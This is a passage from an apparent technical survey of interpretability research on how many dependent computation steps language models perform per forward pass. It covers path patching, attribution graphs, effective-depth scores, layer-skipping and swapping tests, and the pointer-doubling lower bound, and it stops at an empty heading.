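Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, applied similar methods to four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The models received facts and rules and wrote out a deduction step by step. They examined the tokens at which the models were least certain, where the models chose a premise, decided whether to add another, or chose a rule.

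In all four models, the heads that read facts and rules were mostly in earlier layers than the heads that made the choice. In Llama, for example, heads in layers 11 and 12 passed information about a rule's conditions to a head in layer 19. Removing about 3% of all heads, selected for their roles in these choices, reduced the accuracy of individual deduction steps to nearly zero in every model. Removing a random 3% reduced accuracy far less.

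The results support chains of at least two steps within a forward pass, from reading to deciding, but don't establish how long the chains are. Nguyen and colleagues score only pairs of heads, and links from head A to head B and from B to C don't prove a chain from A to C. Some heads have several functions, so B might send C something unrelated to what it received from A. Nguyen and colleagues' procedure, as they define it, also lets a change in the sender reach the receiver through the components between them, whereas Wang and colleagues hold the other heads fixed. The link from layer 11 to layer 19 could therefore contain a chain through some of the 15 sublayers in between.

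The models also write down each conclusion before starting on the next, so no single forward pass has to compute the whole deduction. Studying the same problems without written reasoning would better test how many dependent steps one pass can perform.

### Attribution graphs and the Dallas question

Path patching takes several runs for every connection, which adds up to a lot of compute when the nodes are millions of features instead of 144 heads. Attribution graphs estimate all the connections between features on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues start from the stand-in model described earlier, which replaces the MLPs with features, and hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values on that prompt. This makes the connections between features linear, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms, which are the parts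 of the MLP outputs that the features fail to reproduce. They then prune whatever has little influence on the output.

In the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, and "capital" features feed a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both branches then feed features that promote "Austin". The longest chain in this summary passes through three groups of features: Dallas, Texas and "say Austin".

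Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened that group and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. So the two branches run in parallel, and "Austin" comes after both. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method guarantees some results of this kind, because it prevents indirect effects below the layer where the intervention ends. They regard changes in the model's answer, such as the switch to "Sacramento", as better evidence.

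The shortcut beside the two-step route would appear in the graph as a connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses Texas. The mean path length depends on how much each route carries. If the Texas route carried 70% through three groups and a direct route carried 30% through two, the mean would be 2.7 groups, while the longest path would still have three. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a clear chain like this one is a selected case.

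Addition gives a longer chain. For 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for the final digits 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". This combines with an estimate of the sum's size, which separate features compute in parallel, to give "the sum ends in 95". When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9.

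The feature for the pair is necessary because no single feature can compute "the sum is 5" directly from the two digits. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active above a threshold. Suppose one feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its combined input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 is the same as for those two, so it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, although their sums are 4 and 6.

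### Why the count depends on the method

Paths are shorter when the stand-in model is cross-layer, meaning that each feature can write to all later layers. In two graphs of the same prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found a mean of 2.3 links between tokens and output (1.3 features in between) with the cross-layer design, and 3.7 links (2.7 features) when each feature could write only to its own layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer version had a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in layer 1.

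Merging the chain is reasonable if it only strengthens the same signal. But the single-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph can't show that exchange, so its path is too short if the real model works that way. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this in a small logical model whose true steps are known. The cross-layer method could rewrite a deep multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits, and the usual training penalty for having many active features encouraged this.

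Error terms also shorten paths. They have no inputs in the graph, so every path that reaches one ends there. In two graphs that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, tokens accounted for 61% of the influence on the output with cross-layer features and 37% with single-layer features, and error terms accounted for the rest. Longer paths have more chances to reach an error term, so the measured mean probably gives them too little weight.

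Pruning can raise or lower the step count. For one acronym prompt, raising the pruning threshold from 0.7 to 0.95, which keeps more of the influence on the output, increased the graph from 27 nodes to 236. In the example with $x$, $a$, $b$ and $y$, dropping every link weighted 0.3 or less leaves only the three-step chain x → a → b → y, although 60% of the weight took shorter routes. If we drop weak paths instead of weak links, long chains disappear first. A chain of eight links that each carry 70% has a weight of only 0.06.

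Holding the attention weights fixed hides why a head attends where it does. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph from Ameisen and colleagues connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output "Sally". It doesn't show that a head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, a fact that an earlier head has to record. The graph would leave out more steps for the sentence about Mary and John. The S-inhibition heads affect the name-mover heads only by changing where the name-mover heads attend, so with attention fixed, the chain of four heads would shrink to a single head that copies "Mary".

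The Dallas example suits the method better because the interesting steps seem to happen in the MLPs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extends the graphs by explaining attention weights in terms of features, which should restore some of the missing links.

The graphs are also least reliable across many layers, which is the range that matters for long chains. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the stand-in and the real model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew substantially with each further layer.

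### Removing every path longer than *k*

Measuring the minimum sufficient length directly would avoid most of these choices. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, provide the basis for such a test by giving each path its own copy of the input. The network with two sublayers becomes

$$y = f_2(f_1(x_3) + x_2) + f_1(x_1) + x_0$$

If all four copies are the same, this is the original network. To remove the path through both sublayers, we set $x_3$ to a different input, such as the Oakland question instead of the Dallas one, and leave the other copies unchanged.

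A network with 160 sublayers would need $2^{160}$ copies, but a test based only on length doesn't have to handle paths separately. Let $o_\ell^{(d)}$ be the output of sublayer $\ell$ when only paths of length $d$ or less carry the original input $x$:

$$o_\ell^{(d)} = f_\ell\Big(x + \sum_{j<\ell} o_j^{(d-1)}\Big)$$

The starting values $o_j^{(0)}$ are the sublayer outputs from the run on the Oakland question. The stream before the final normalisation is then $x + \sum_\ell o_\ell^{(k)}$, and every path longer than $k$ carries Oakland instead of Dallas. Each increase in $k$ requires one more forward pass, so a sweep over all lengths of an 80-layer model takes about 160 passes. If the model outputs "Sacramento" up to $k = 11$ and "Austin" from 12 onwards, the minimum sufficient length for this pair of questions is 12 sublayers.

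This procedure would correctly handle an operation spread over several layers. Six MLPs that independently retrieve Texas from "Dallas" are all on short paths, so they count as one step. If each MLP can work only after the previous one has strengthened the signal, they count as six.

None of the studies described so far runs this test on a language model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues come closest, in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. They studied two induction heads in the second layer, which help the model repeat earlier text, and removed the paths into them that pass through first-layer heads. Their score is 100% if the error on each token doesn't change and 0% if the result is as bad as ignoring the induction heads. Removing those paths from the values lowered the score to 64.1%, and removing them from the queries lowered it to 48.7%, so the longer paths matter.

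Much of the loss came from first-layer heads attending from a token to itself. Restoring only those paths raised the scores to 86.2% and 72.6%. But such a head does little more than rewrite the token's own vector in another form, so it adds a sublayer to the path but little computation. A sweep over $k$ would count these rewrites as steps too, so it would be useful to run it on one-hop questions as well. The extra path length that a two-hop question needs is more informative than its total path length.

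Deleting whole layers is a poor substitute for the test because it removes short paths as well as long ones. In the 54-module network that Veit and colleagues studied, deleting 10 modules leaves about 1.5% of the 17-module paths and 34% of the 5-module paths. Performance fell slightly after 10 deletions and severely after 20, which leave 9% of the 5-module paths, so the decline can't show which path lengths the network needed.

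Like other patching, the test by path length mixes activations from two prompts, so part of any damage may come from the mismatch.

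## Effective-depth scores for whole models

The path-length test would give one number for one pair of prompts. Researchers who want a single figure for a whole model use quicker measurements and usually call the result effective depth. The name covers several different quantities, and none of the figures below is a count of dependent steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) gives a 64-layer Qwen model an effective depth of 46, 58 or 60 layers on the same school mathematics problems, depending on which of three definitions is used. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) gives another 64-layer Qwen model an effective depth of 1.34.

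### How much each layer changes the residual stream

Csordás and colleagues started this line of work with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Most of their measurements use ten random problems from GSM8K. The simplest compares the length of a layer's contribution with the length of the stream it joins:

$$r_l = \frac{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}$$

This relative norm stays fairly steady through the first half of the network, then drops sharply near the middle, especially for attention. It rises again in the last few layers.

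Relative norms fall with depth partly because the residual stream grows as layers add to it. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already in the stream. After 10 layers the stream has length $\sqrt{10}$, so the next contribution is 32% as long as the stream. This falls to 16% after 40 layers and 11% after 79. A late layer can therefore have a low relative norm even if everything it writes is new. But this decline is gradual, so it doesn't explain the sharp drop that Csordás and colleagues found.

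They also measured the cosine similarity between each contribution and the stream. A value near zero means the layer writes something new, a negative value means it erases part of the stream, and a positive value means it strengthens what is there. In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity starts near zero, is positive for a few layers, and is then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle, where the relative norm falls, it turns positive and stays positive.

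A positive cosine similarity can hide new information, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a contribution with 3 units along the stream and 4 units at right angles to it has a cosine similarity of 0.6. This looks like strengthening, although the larger part of the contribution is new.

### Skipping a layer

Interventions come closer to measuring dependence. Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt normally, then ran it again with layer *s* skipped, so that the stream passed unchanged from layer *s* to layer *s* + 1. For each later layer *l* they computed how much its contribution changed:

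$$C(s,l) = \frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l \rVert}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the residual stream in the run that skips layer *s*. The value is 0 if skipping layer *s* leaves layer *l*'s contribution unchanged, and 1 if the change is as large as the contribution itself. They took the maximum over all token positions and prompts, because some late layers may matter only for the rare problems that need deep computation.

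Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on the contributions of the layers after it, but changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers do important work, but mostly independently of each other.

A variant of the test skips the layer only at tokens up to a chosen one and measures the effect only on the tokens after it. The second half of the network then had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top, so the late layers at one token evidently write little that later tokens use. The logit lens shows a similar change at about the same layer, where its top five tokens begin to agree much more with the model's final top five. The paper's interpretation is that the first half of the network gathers and combines information and the second half adjusts the probabilities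 of the next token.

The pattern held for the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and, less clearly, for the smaller Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, however, early layers hardly used what other early layers had written at previous tokens. Information began to move between tokens only around layer 40, and from then on all the earlier layers mattered. If this reading is right, the model has important dependent steps in its later layers.

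### The depth score and the stretched-out network

To compare easy and hard problems, Csordás and colleagues reduced the results of skipping to one number. The importance $e_l$ of layer *l* is its average effect on all later layers at later tokens, and the depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

If only layers 10 and 30 had any effect, and their effects were equal, the score would be 20. If layer 30 had three times the effect of layer 10, the score would be 25.

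They computed the score on 20 random examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems with official difficulty ratings, and 20 for each number of hops in MQuAKE. The score did not rise with difficulty level or number of hops.

In a separate experiment, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, they trained a matrix to predict the large model's residual stream from the small model's on the same text. Layers at the same relative position matched best, so layer 24 of 48 corresponds roughly to layer 14 of 28. They infer that the large model does the same kind of computation in smaller steps. If it used its extra layers to compute results that the small model never reaches, some of its layers should be hard to predict.

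They tested only this one pair, which they list as a limitation, because training the matrices took 80 GPU-days. Another weakness is the error measure, which divides the length of the prediction error by the length of the whole vector. A matrix could therefore miss the few directions that encode an intermediate result and still look accurate.

### The argument that models do not compose results

From these results Csordás and colleagues infer that the models do not break a problem into parts, solve the parts and combine the solutions. The argument has four steps:

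1. A layer can only use what earlier layers have written, so a problem with more steps should use more layers and reach deeper ones.
2. Higher MATH levels and longer MQuAKE chains have more steps.
3. The depth score rises when a model uses deeper layers.
4. The depth score does not rise, so the models do not compute the extra steps in sequence.

A question with more steps may still need only the first half of the network. If each hop takes five layers, a four-hop question needs 20, and the first half of Llama 3.1 70B has 40. The skipping test is compatible with this, since it found strong effects between layers in the first half. The second half would then be free to adjust probabilities. This explains the idle second half better than it explains the flat depth score, because a longer chain within the first half should still move the weighted average a little, unless the model starts longer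 chains earlier instead of finishing them later.

MATH levels only loosely measure the number of steps. A problem can be hard because it needs an unusual idea or a long calculation, and a model that writes out a long calculation spreads it over many forward passes, each of which may do only a small part. The hop counts in MQuAKE are closer to a step count, but a model can answer some multi-hop questions by a shortcut, so a four-hop question may take no more steps than a two-hop one.

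The depth score also counts only effects on later tokens. In the Dallas question, the network might retrieve Texas at "Dallas" and then look up the capital at "is", the last token. The second lookup goes straight into the output, so the score would give it no weight, however many layers it used.

Averaging can hide a change in a few layers. Suppose that in an 80-layer model, layers 1 to 40 each have an importance of 1 and layers 41 to 80 each have an importance of 0.1. The depth score is 24.1. If a harder problem raised the importance of layers 41 to 45 to 0.5, the score would rise only to 25.0. With 20 examples per difficulty level, a shift of less than one layer would be easy to miss. Averaging can also exaggerate a change. For the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, the aggregate measurement suggested a significant increase in computation depth, although individual examples had barely changed.

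Most of these objections don't undermine the finding about Llama's second half, since the skipping test covers all tokens and takes the maximum instead of the mean. The finding is fair evidence that late layers in Llama 3.1 70B seldom build on each other when the model works on school mathematics. It is much weaker evidence that the model never composes results, and Csordás and colleagues say they don't know how the models solve complex problems without doing so. The finding also doesn't carry over to every model, since Claude Opus 4.5 still seemed to combine results late in the network in the arithmetic test with the Jacobian lens.

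### Family stories with two to ten hops

A better test would vary the number of steps directly and confine the answer to one token. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) did this with generated stories about family relationships. In one two-hop story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister. The text stops where the model has to name Elizabeth's relation to Michael, and the correct continuation is "daughter". The stories have two to ten hops, with 100 stories for each length, and there are 14 possible answers. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families and had up to 14 billion parameters.

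The answers became readable with the logit lens about two thirds of the way through every model. In most small models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every chain length, but these models did badly on the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-Reasoning and two 7B Qwen models, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on short chains than on long ones.

Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story and patched the original activations back in, one layer and token at a time. They used about 30 stories per setting, keeping only those where the change altered the prediction. When the chain was longer, information about the changed relation generally left its own token in earlier layers. The models thus spread the work over more layers by starting sooner, so the average layer number in the depth score need not rise.

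Curth and colleagues call the evidence for pretrained models limited. The evidence became clearer after they fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, and was strongest when the training did not have to preserve the models' general language ability. Even if a model uses more layers for a longer chain, we can't infer the number of dependent steps from that, because a network that combines neighbouring relations in pairs could resolve ten relations in four rounds.

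### Three cut-offs for where computation ends

Hu and colleagues turned the qualitative pattern in Llama into numbers for the Qwen 2.5 family. They define effective depth in three ways:

- Cosine: the layer at which the average cosine similarity between contributions and stream changes from negative to positive.
- KL divergence: the layer at which the difference between the logit lens prediction and the final prediction falls below half of its maximum. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.
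- Overlap: the first layer at which the top five tokens of the logit lens and the top five of the final prediction overlap by more than 0.3.

For the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, these definitions give the following layers, counted from zero, with the share of the network in brackets:

| Model | Layers | Cosine | KL divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 20 (75%) | 22 (82%) | 23 (86%) |
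| 7B | 28 | 20 (75%) | 25 (93%) | 26 (96%) |
| 14B | 48 | 32 (69%) | 41 (88%) | 45 (96%) |
| 32B | 64 | 46 (73%) | 58 (92%) | 60 (95%) |

The number of effective layers grows with model size, but their share of all layers stays roughly constant, rising slightly on the two logit lens measures. Hu and colleagues infer that larger models repeat the same pattern over more layers.

Hu and colleagues then compared base models with versions trained on long written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. For the 32B model on GSM8K, the three cut-offs were 46, 57 and 59 before this training and 42, 55 and 58 after it. Deeper computation in each forward pass therefore doesn't seem to explain the reasoning models' better results. Hu and colleagues attribute these results to the models' ability to reason over longer texts.

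Task difficulty made little difference either. The 32B instruction-tuned model had a cosine cut-off of 43 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday understanding, 46 on GSM8K, and 43 on AIME24, a set of secondary-school competition problems. As Curth and colleagues point out, these figures average over all the tokens of an answer. The answer to a competition problem contains a few tokens that depend on hard reasoning and many that follow almost automatically from the preceding words. If the hard tokens used ten extra layers and made up 5% of the answer, the average would rise by half a layer.

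The cut-offs can also vary sharply between datasets. By KL divergence, the 1.5B reasoning model has an effective depth of 20 on HellaSwag, 24 on AIME24 and 1 on GSM8K. A brief dip in the curve would be enough to produce the GSM8K score. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

Even a stable cut-off would not measure serial depth. The logit lens cut-offs mark where the prediction starts to resemble the final one, and a model could reach that point through one long chain of dependent steps or through many short ones. In the table, these cut-offs also fall 82% to 96% of the way through the network, which fits poorly with the conclusion that half of the layers do little.

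### A score with a reference value below two

Gahtan and colleagues compare the states of the residual stream at different layers. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through each model, averaged the stream over the tokens of each passage, and collected the results for layer *i* in a matrix $H_i$ with one row per passage. After centring the columns, they compared two layers with a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

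$$S_{ij} = \frac{\lVert H_j^\top H_i \rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_i^\top H_i \rVert_F\, \lVert H_j^\top H_j \rVert_F}$$

The subscript F means the square root of the sum of squared entries. The similarity is 1 if the two layers arrange the passages in the same way, apart from a rotation or a change of scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. The effective depth of a model with *L* layers is $L^2$ divided by the sum of the similarities over all pairs of layers, including each layer with itself:

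$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}}$$

Gahtan and colleagues write the same quantity as a weighted sum of the average similarities between layers one apart, two apart, and so on. If the layers' states were all unrelated, the similarities would add up to *L* and the effective depth would be *L*. If the states were all the same, the sum would be $L^2$ and the effective depth would be 1.

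A transformer can't get near *L*, because each state contains the previous one. As a reference value, Gahtan and colleagues work out the score of an ideal network in which every update is unrelated to all the others and varies by the same amount:

1. The stream after layer *i* is the sum of *i* updates.
2. For *i* < *j*, the two states share the first *i* updates, which gives a similarity of $i/j$.
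3. The similarities of layer *j* with all earlier layers add up to $(1 + 2 + \dots + (j-1))/j = (j-1)/2$.
4. Over all layers these sums come to $L(L-1)/4$. Counting each pair in both orders and adding the *L* ones on the diagonal gives $L(L+1)/2$.

The effective depth of the ideal network is therefore

$$F_L = \frac{L^2}{L(L+1)/2} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

With three layers this is 1.5, and with 32 layers it is 1.94. It never reaches 2, even though every layer contributes something new.

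Of the 16 language models that Gahtan and colleagues measured, 15 scored 21% to 44% lower than the ideal network of the same depth. Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, scored 1.47. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, scored 2.30, compared with 1.96 for its ideal network, but fell below 1.96 after the researchers rescaled every token's vector to the same length. This suggests that a few unusually long vectors had caused the high score.

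Llama's score of 1.47 is 4.6% of its 32 layers, but Gahtan and colleagues argue that this doesn't mean the model uses less than 5% of them. The ideal network would get only 6% at the same depth. Models with random weights, which can't do anything useful, score about as low as trained ones. Training raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from about 1.1 to about 1.5 and lowered that of Qwen3.5-4B from about 1.5 to about 1.1. Pruning studies also find that engineers can remove 25% to 50% of a model's layers with a modest loss in performance, far less than the 95% that would be unused if the model relied on only 5%.

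The shortfall below the reference needs a separate explanation. Gahtan and colleagues predicted each model's score from the actual sizes of its updates and starting vector, and the measured scores were still lower. When they also included the actual similarity between updates, the predictions fell below the measured scores for all 16 models. Similar updates can therefore account for the whole gap. But similar updates may still do useful work, and the similarity measure doesn't change if a layer rotates the whole stream.

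A high score does not by itself mean that a model works well. In one experiment on small 12-layer networks, researchers weakened the residual connection by multiplying the stream by a constant before each addition. A constant of 0.25 raised the score from 9% to 27% of the layer count, but those networks never learned to predict text better than a model that uses only character frequencies.

### The curse of depth and *DepthBench*

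Small updates in late layers have a known cause in the standard design, which normalises the stream before each sublayer. The stream's norm grows with depth, and normalisation divides by that norm. If the norm is four times as large, the same change to the stream moves the next sublayer's input about a quarter as far. According to *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Sun and colleagues named the weak contribution of deep layers the "curse of depth" in 2025. They proposed a remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$.

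*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares otherwise identical models with 12 to 32 layers and reports that layers in the deeper ones are less useful and more redundant. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that standard models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, although the 512-layer result comes from a single training run at a learning rate shared by all designs.

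DepthBench uses such gains and losses as the definition. Its effective computational depth is the amount of sequential computation a model can exploit, and Wang and colleagues measure it by the benefit of additional layers when the overall budget stays fixed. They trained models of about 400 million parameters from scratch and made the deeper ones narrower to compensate. Each design had its own best learning rate. The table shows the loss on held-out text, where lower is better:

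| Design | 16 layers, width 1,216 | 32 layers, width 896 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with four parallel ones, and the network learns how each sublayer reads from, writes to and mixes them. With full attention residuals, each sublayer reads a weighted mixture of all earlier outputs instead of their plain sum. Both designs kept improving up to 70 layers. Doubling the number of layers lowered the probability of the correct next token by about 2% on average for the standard design, but raised it by about 3% for hyper-connections.

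Not every related design has this advantage. The variant that constrains the mixing did best at 24 layers, and the variant that groups the layers into blocks did best at 20. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K3 use designs from this family. At 1.6 billion parameters, attention residuals still gained from depth, but hyper-connections no longer showed a clear improvement.

This definition compares the benefit of extra layers with that of extra width, so it can't show that extra layers are idle. The 32-layer standard model has a residual stream a quarter narrower than the 16-layer one, and its higher loss may only mean that losing width hurt slightly more than adding depth helped. A lower loss wouldn't show that a model uses longer chains of dependent steps either, because sixteen extra layers that each improve an estimate independently would also lower the loss. For this reason, Wang and colleagues also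 tested individual layers.

### Removing and swapping layers

Several studies before 2025 found that trained models tolerate surprisingly large changes to their layers. Csordás and colleagues report that Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) could skip a layer or swap neighbouring ones with little damage, except at the start and end of the network. Gromov and colleagues (2024) removed half of a model's layers without much effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, although performance on mathematics fell. These studies tested older models and mostly measured which tasks the models could still do.

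DepthBench adds a more precise version for 32-layer models. Wang and colleagues applied the skipping test of Csordás and colleagues and counted how many pairs of layers in the last three quarters of the network had an effect above 0.45. They also swapped pairs of layers and recorded the relative change in loss:

$$P(\ell_1,\ell_2) = \frac{|\mathcal{L}(M) - \mathcal{L}(M_{\text{swap}(\ell_1,\ell_2)})|}{\mathcal{L}(M)}$$

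Here $\mathcal{L}(M)$ is the loss of the original model and the other term is its loss after the swap.

| Design | Pairs with a skipping effect above 0.45 | Pairs with a swapping effect above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 1% | about 8% |
| Hyper-connections | about 7% | about 35% |
| Full attention residuals | about 16% | about 46% |

The designs that gain from depth also have layers that depend more on each other and on their order. Removing single layers gave a different ranking. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the hyper-connection model behaved much like the standard one: removing the first layer greatly reduced accuracy, while removing most later layers reduced it modestly. A long stack of layers can therefore be useful even when removing one of them has little effect on accuracy.

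*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that models that gain layers during training have higher effective-depth scores than ordinary ones, with one exception on MQuAKE.

### Redundant layers, late layers and parallel computation

A strictly serial procedure can have small, similar or removable layers, so these properties don't show that the layers compute in parallel. For example, four identical layers could compute the square root of 2 by each replacing the current estimate $x$ with $(x + 2/x)/2$. Starting from 1, the estimates are 1.5, 1.4167, 1.414216 and 1.414214, and every step needs the result of the one before.

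The updates shrink from 0.5 to about 0.000002. The layers are identical, so swapping any two changes nothing. Removing any one leaves three steps, which still give 1.414 to three decimals. The stack looks redundant on all these measures, but its used serial depth for that answer is three.

A layer that is both late and necessary for the answer can still be part of a parallel computation. Suppose a network completes the acronym "DAG" by looking up one letter in each of layers 5, 20 and 35 and then joining them. Removing any of the three lookups makes the answer wrong, but each lookup reads only its own word, so all three could have run in the same layer.

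| Measurement | Four square-root steps | Three letter lookups |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the updates | shrinks quickly | can be equal |
| Effect of removing one layer on the answer | tiny | large |
| Effect of swapping two layers | none | none |
| Effect of skipping one layer on the next one's update | large | none |
| Longest chain | four steps | one lookup, then the joining step |

Only the effect on later updates separates the two cases correctly, so the weak effects between late layers in Llama 3.1 70B are better evidence of parallel work than the small size of those layers' updates or how easily the layers can be removed.

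Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, distinguish three ways a model can use its layers. In compositional assembly, later layers build more abstract results from earlier ones. In procedural assembly, the layers take small steps along a smooth path, like the time steps of a simulation. In ensemble averaging, many layers make similar estimates, and their errors partly cancel. Procedural assembly and ensemble averaging both consist of small, similar updates, but only ensemble averaging is parallel.

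In Pythia-410M, the middle layers all turned the residual stream by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. The residual stream of the remaining 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly changed in the middle layers. In Pythia models with more layers, each middle layer turned the stream by a smaller angle, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. This is evidence against compositional assembly for most layers, because if most layers worked that way, a deeper model should add new kinds of layers and leave the early ones unchanged.

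To separate the two remaining possibilities, Liu and colleagues compared the directions of successive updates and found them mostly far apart, which doesn't fit a smooth path. They also fitted about 200 loss values from the Chinchilla models, a 2022 family with many combinations of size and training data. The depth-dependent part of the loss fell approximately as 1 divided by the number of layers (fitted exponent 1.2 ± 0.3), but averaging and smooth paths can both produce such a curve. After comparing the language models with small networks trained on known functions, they concluded that most layers work like an ensemble.

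That conclusion describes the average token of ordinary text. Liu and colleagues say that no single pattern fully explains the models, and that the first and last layers behave differently. A model could average over most layers for most words and still run a chain of lookups for the few words that need one. Those few words would barely affect a loss averaged over all tokens.

The skipping test is an imperfect detector of dependence. Removing a contribution changes the length of the residual stream vector, and normalisation then rescales the input to every later layer, so a layer may respond even if it never used the removed information. Also, as with pairs of attention heads, forty strong links in a row would not establish a chain of forty dependent steps.

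## Tests on tasks and networks whose step count is known

Researchers can also use the task, instead of the model's activations, to find a lower bound on the serial depth it uses. If no algorithm of reasonable size can solve a class of problems in fewer than five dependent steps, then a model that solves them in one forward pass must take at least five. The architecture gives an upper bound.

The lower bound has to come from accuracy over many questions, because a model can get any single question right by luck or from memory. Let $a_s$ be the highest accuracy on a test that an algorithm of reasonable size can reach in at most $s$ dependent steps. If a model's accuracy is clearly higher than $a_s$, it takes more than $s$ steps on at least some of the questions. The baseline $a_s$ can be well above chance. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains a given city could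 repeat the city's name, which is correct for Boston, Denver, Phoenix and Atlanta.

### Conditions for a lower bound

A claim that a task requires a certain number of dependent steps needs a proof, or at least a good argument. Counting the hops in the task's wording isn't enough, because pointer doubling can follow eight links in three rounds.

The questions also have to be free of shortcuts. For example, a question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended steps are to retrieve 1984, then the Los Angeles Games, then the United States. But Johansson is American, so a model that associates her with her own country gets the right answer without retrieving the year. A useful test leaves out such questions, and Biran and colleagues tried to filter them out.

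Finally, the answer must not be in the training data. Nobody can check this reliably for a model trained on a large part of the web, so many studies use invented facts.

These conditions matter only when a model succeeds. A failure doesn't set an upper bound on the number of steps a model can take, because the model may lack a fact or may not have learned to combine the facts.

### Following links in a prompt

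Sanford and colleagues studied a task that meets the conditions well. The input is a string of letters. One hop goes from a letter to its previous occurrence and then to the letter right after that. For the last letter of "baebcabebdea", the previous *a* is the sixth letter, and *b* follows it, so one hop leads to *b*. The *b* before that one is the fourth letter, and *c* follows it, so two hops lead to *c*. The network has to give the result of *k* hops for every position.

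The construction that solves this in $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers needs only one attention head per layer and a residual stream whose width doesn't grow with the length of the text. Sanford and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers, assuming an unproved conjecture. The conjecture is that parallel computers with limited memory per machine need a number of rounds proportional to $\log N$ to distinguish one ring of *N* nodes from two rings of *N*/2 nodes. If it holds, any transformer whose width times number of heads grows more slowly than *k* needs a number of layers at least proportional to $\log k$.

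The theorem doesn't give a number for 16 hops because it leaves the constant unspecified. Its condition on width also matters. A string of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet contains 200 bits, which easily fit into one vector of a few hundred numbers. The proofs allow an MLP to compute any function of its input vector, so a network that wide could collect the whole string at one position and solve the task there. A real MLP of limited size couldn't do that, but the theorem doesn't account for MLP size.

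Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers and 500,000 to 5 million parameters on strings of this kind, with *k* between 0 and 16. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five layers for 8 and six layers for 16. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate pointers in the construction, so the networks seem to have learned something like pointer doubling.

Assuming one dependent lookup per hop would imply that a network with six attention sublayers performs 16 lookups in a row, which is impossible. Not every architecture can use parallel work to shorten the task in this way. Sanford and colleagues prove that, to follow *k* hops, recurrent networks need *k* layers unless their state is very large, and a one-layer transformer needs at least *k* tokens of written reasoning unless it is very wide.

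### Chains of facts learned in training

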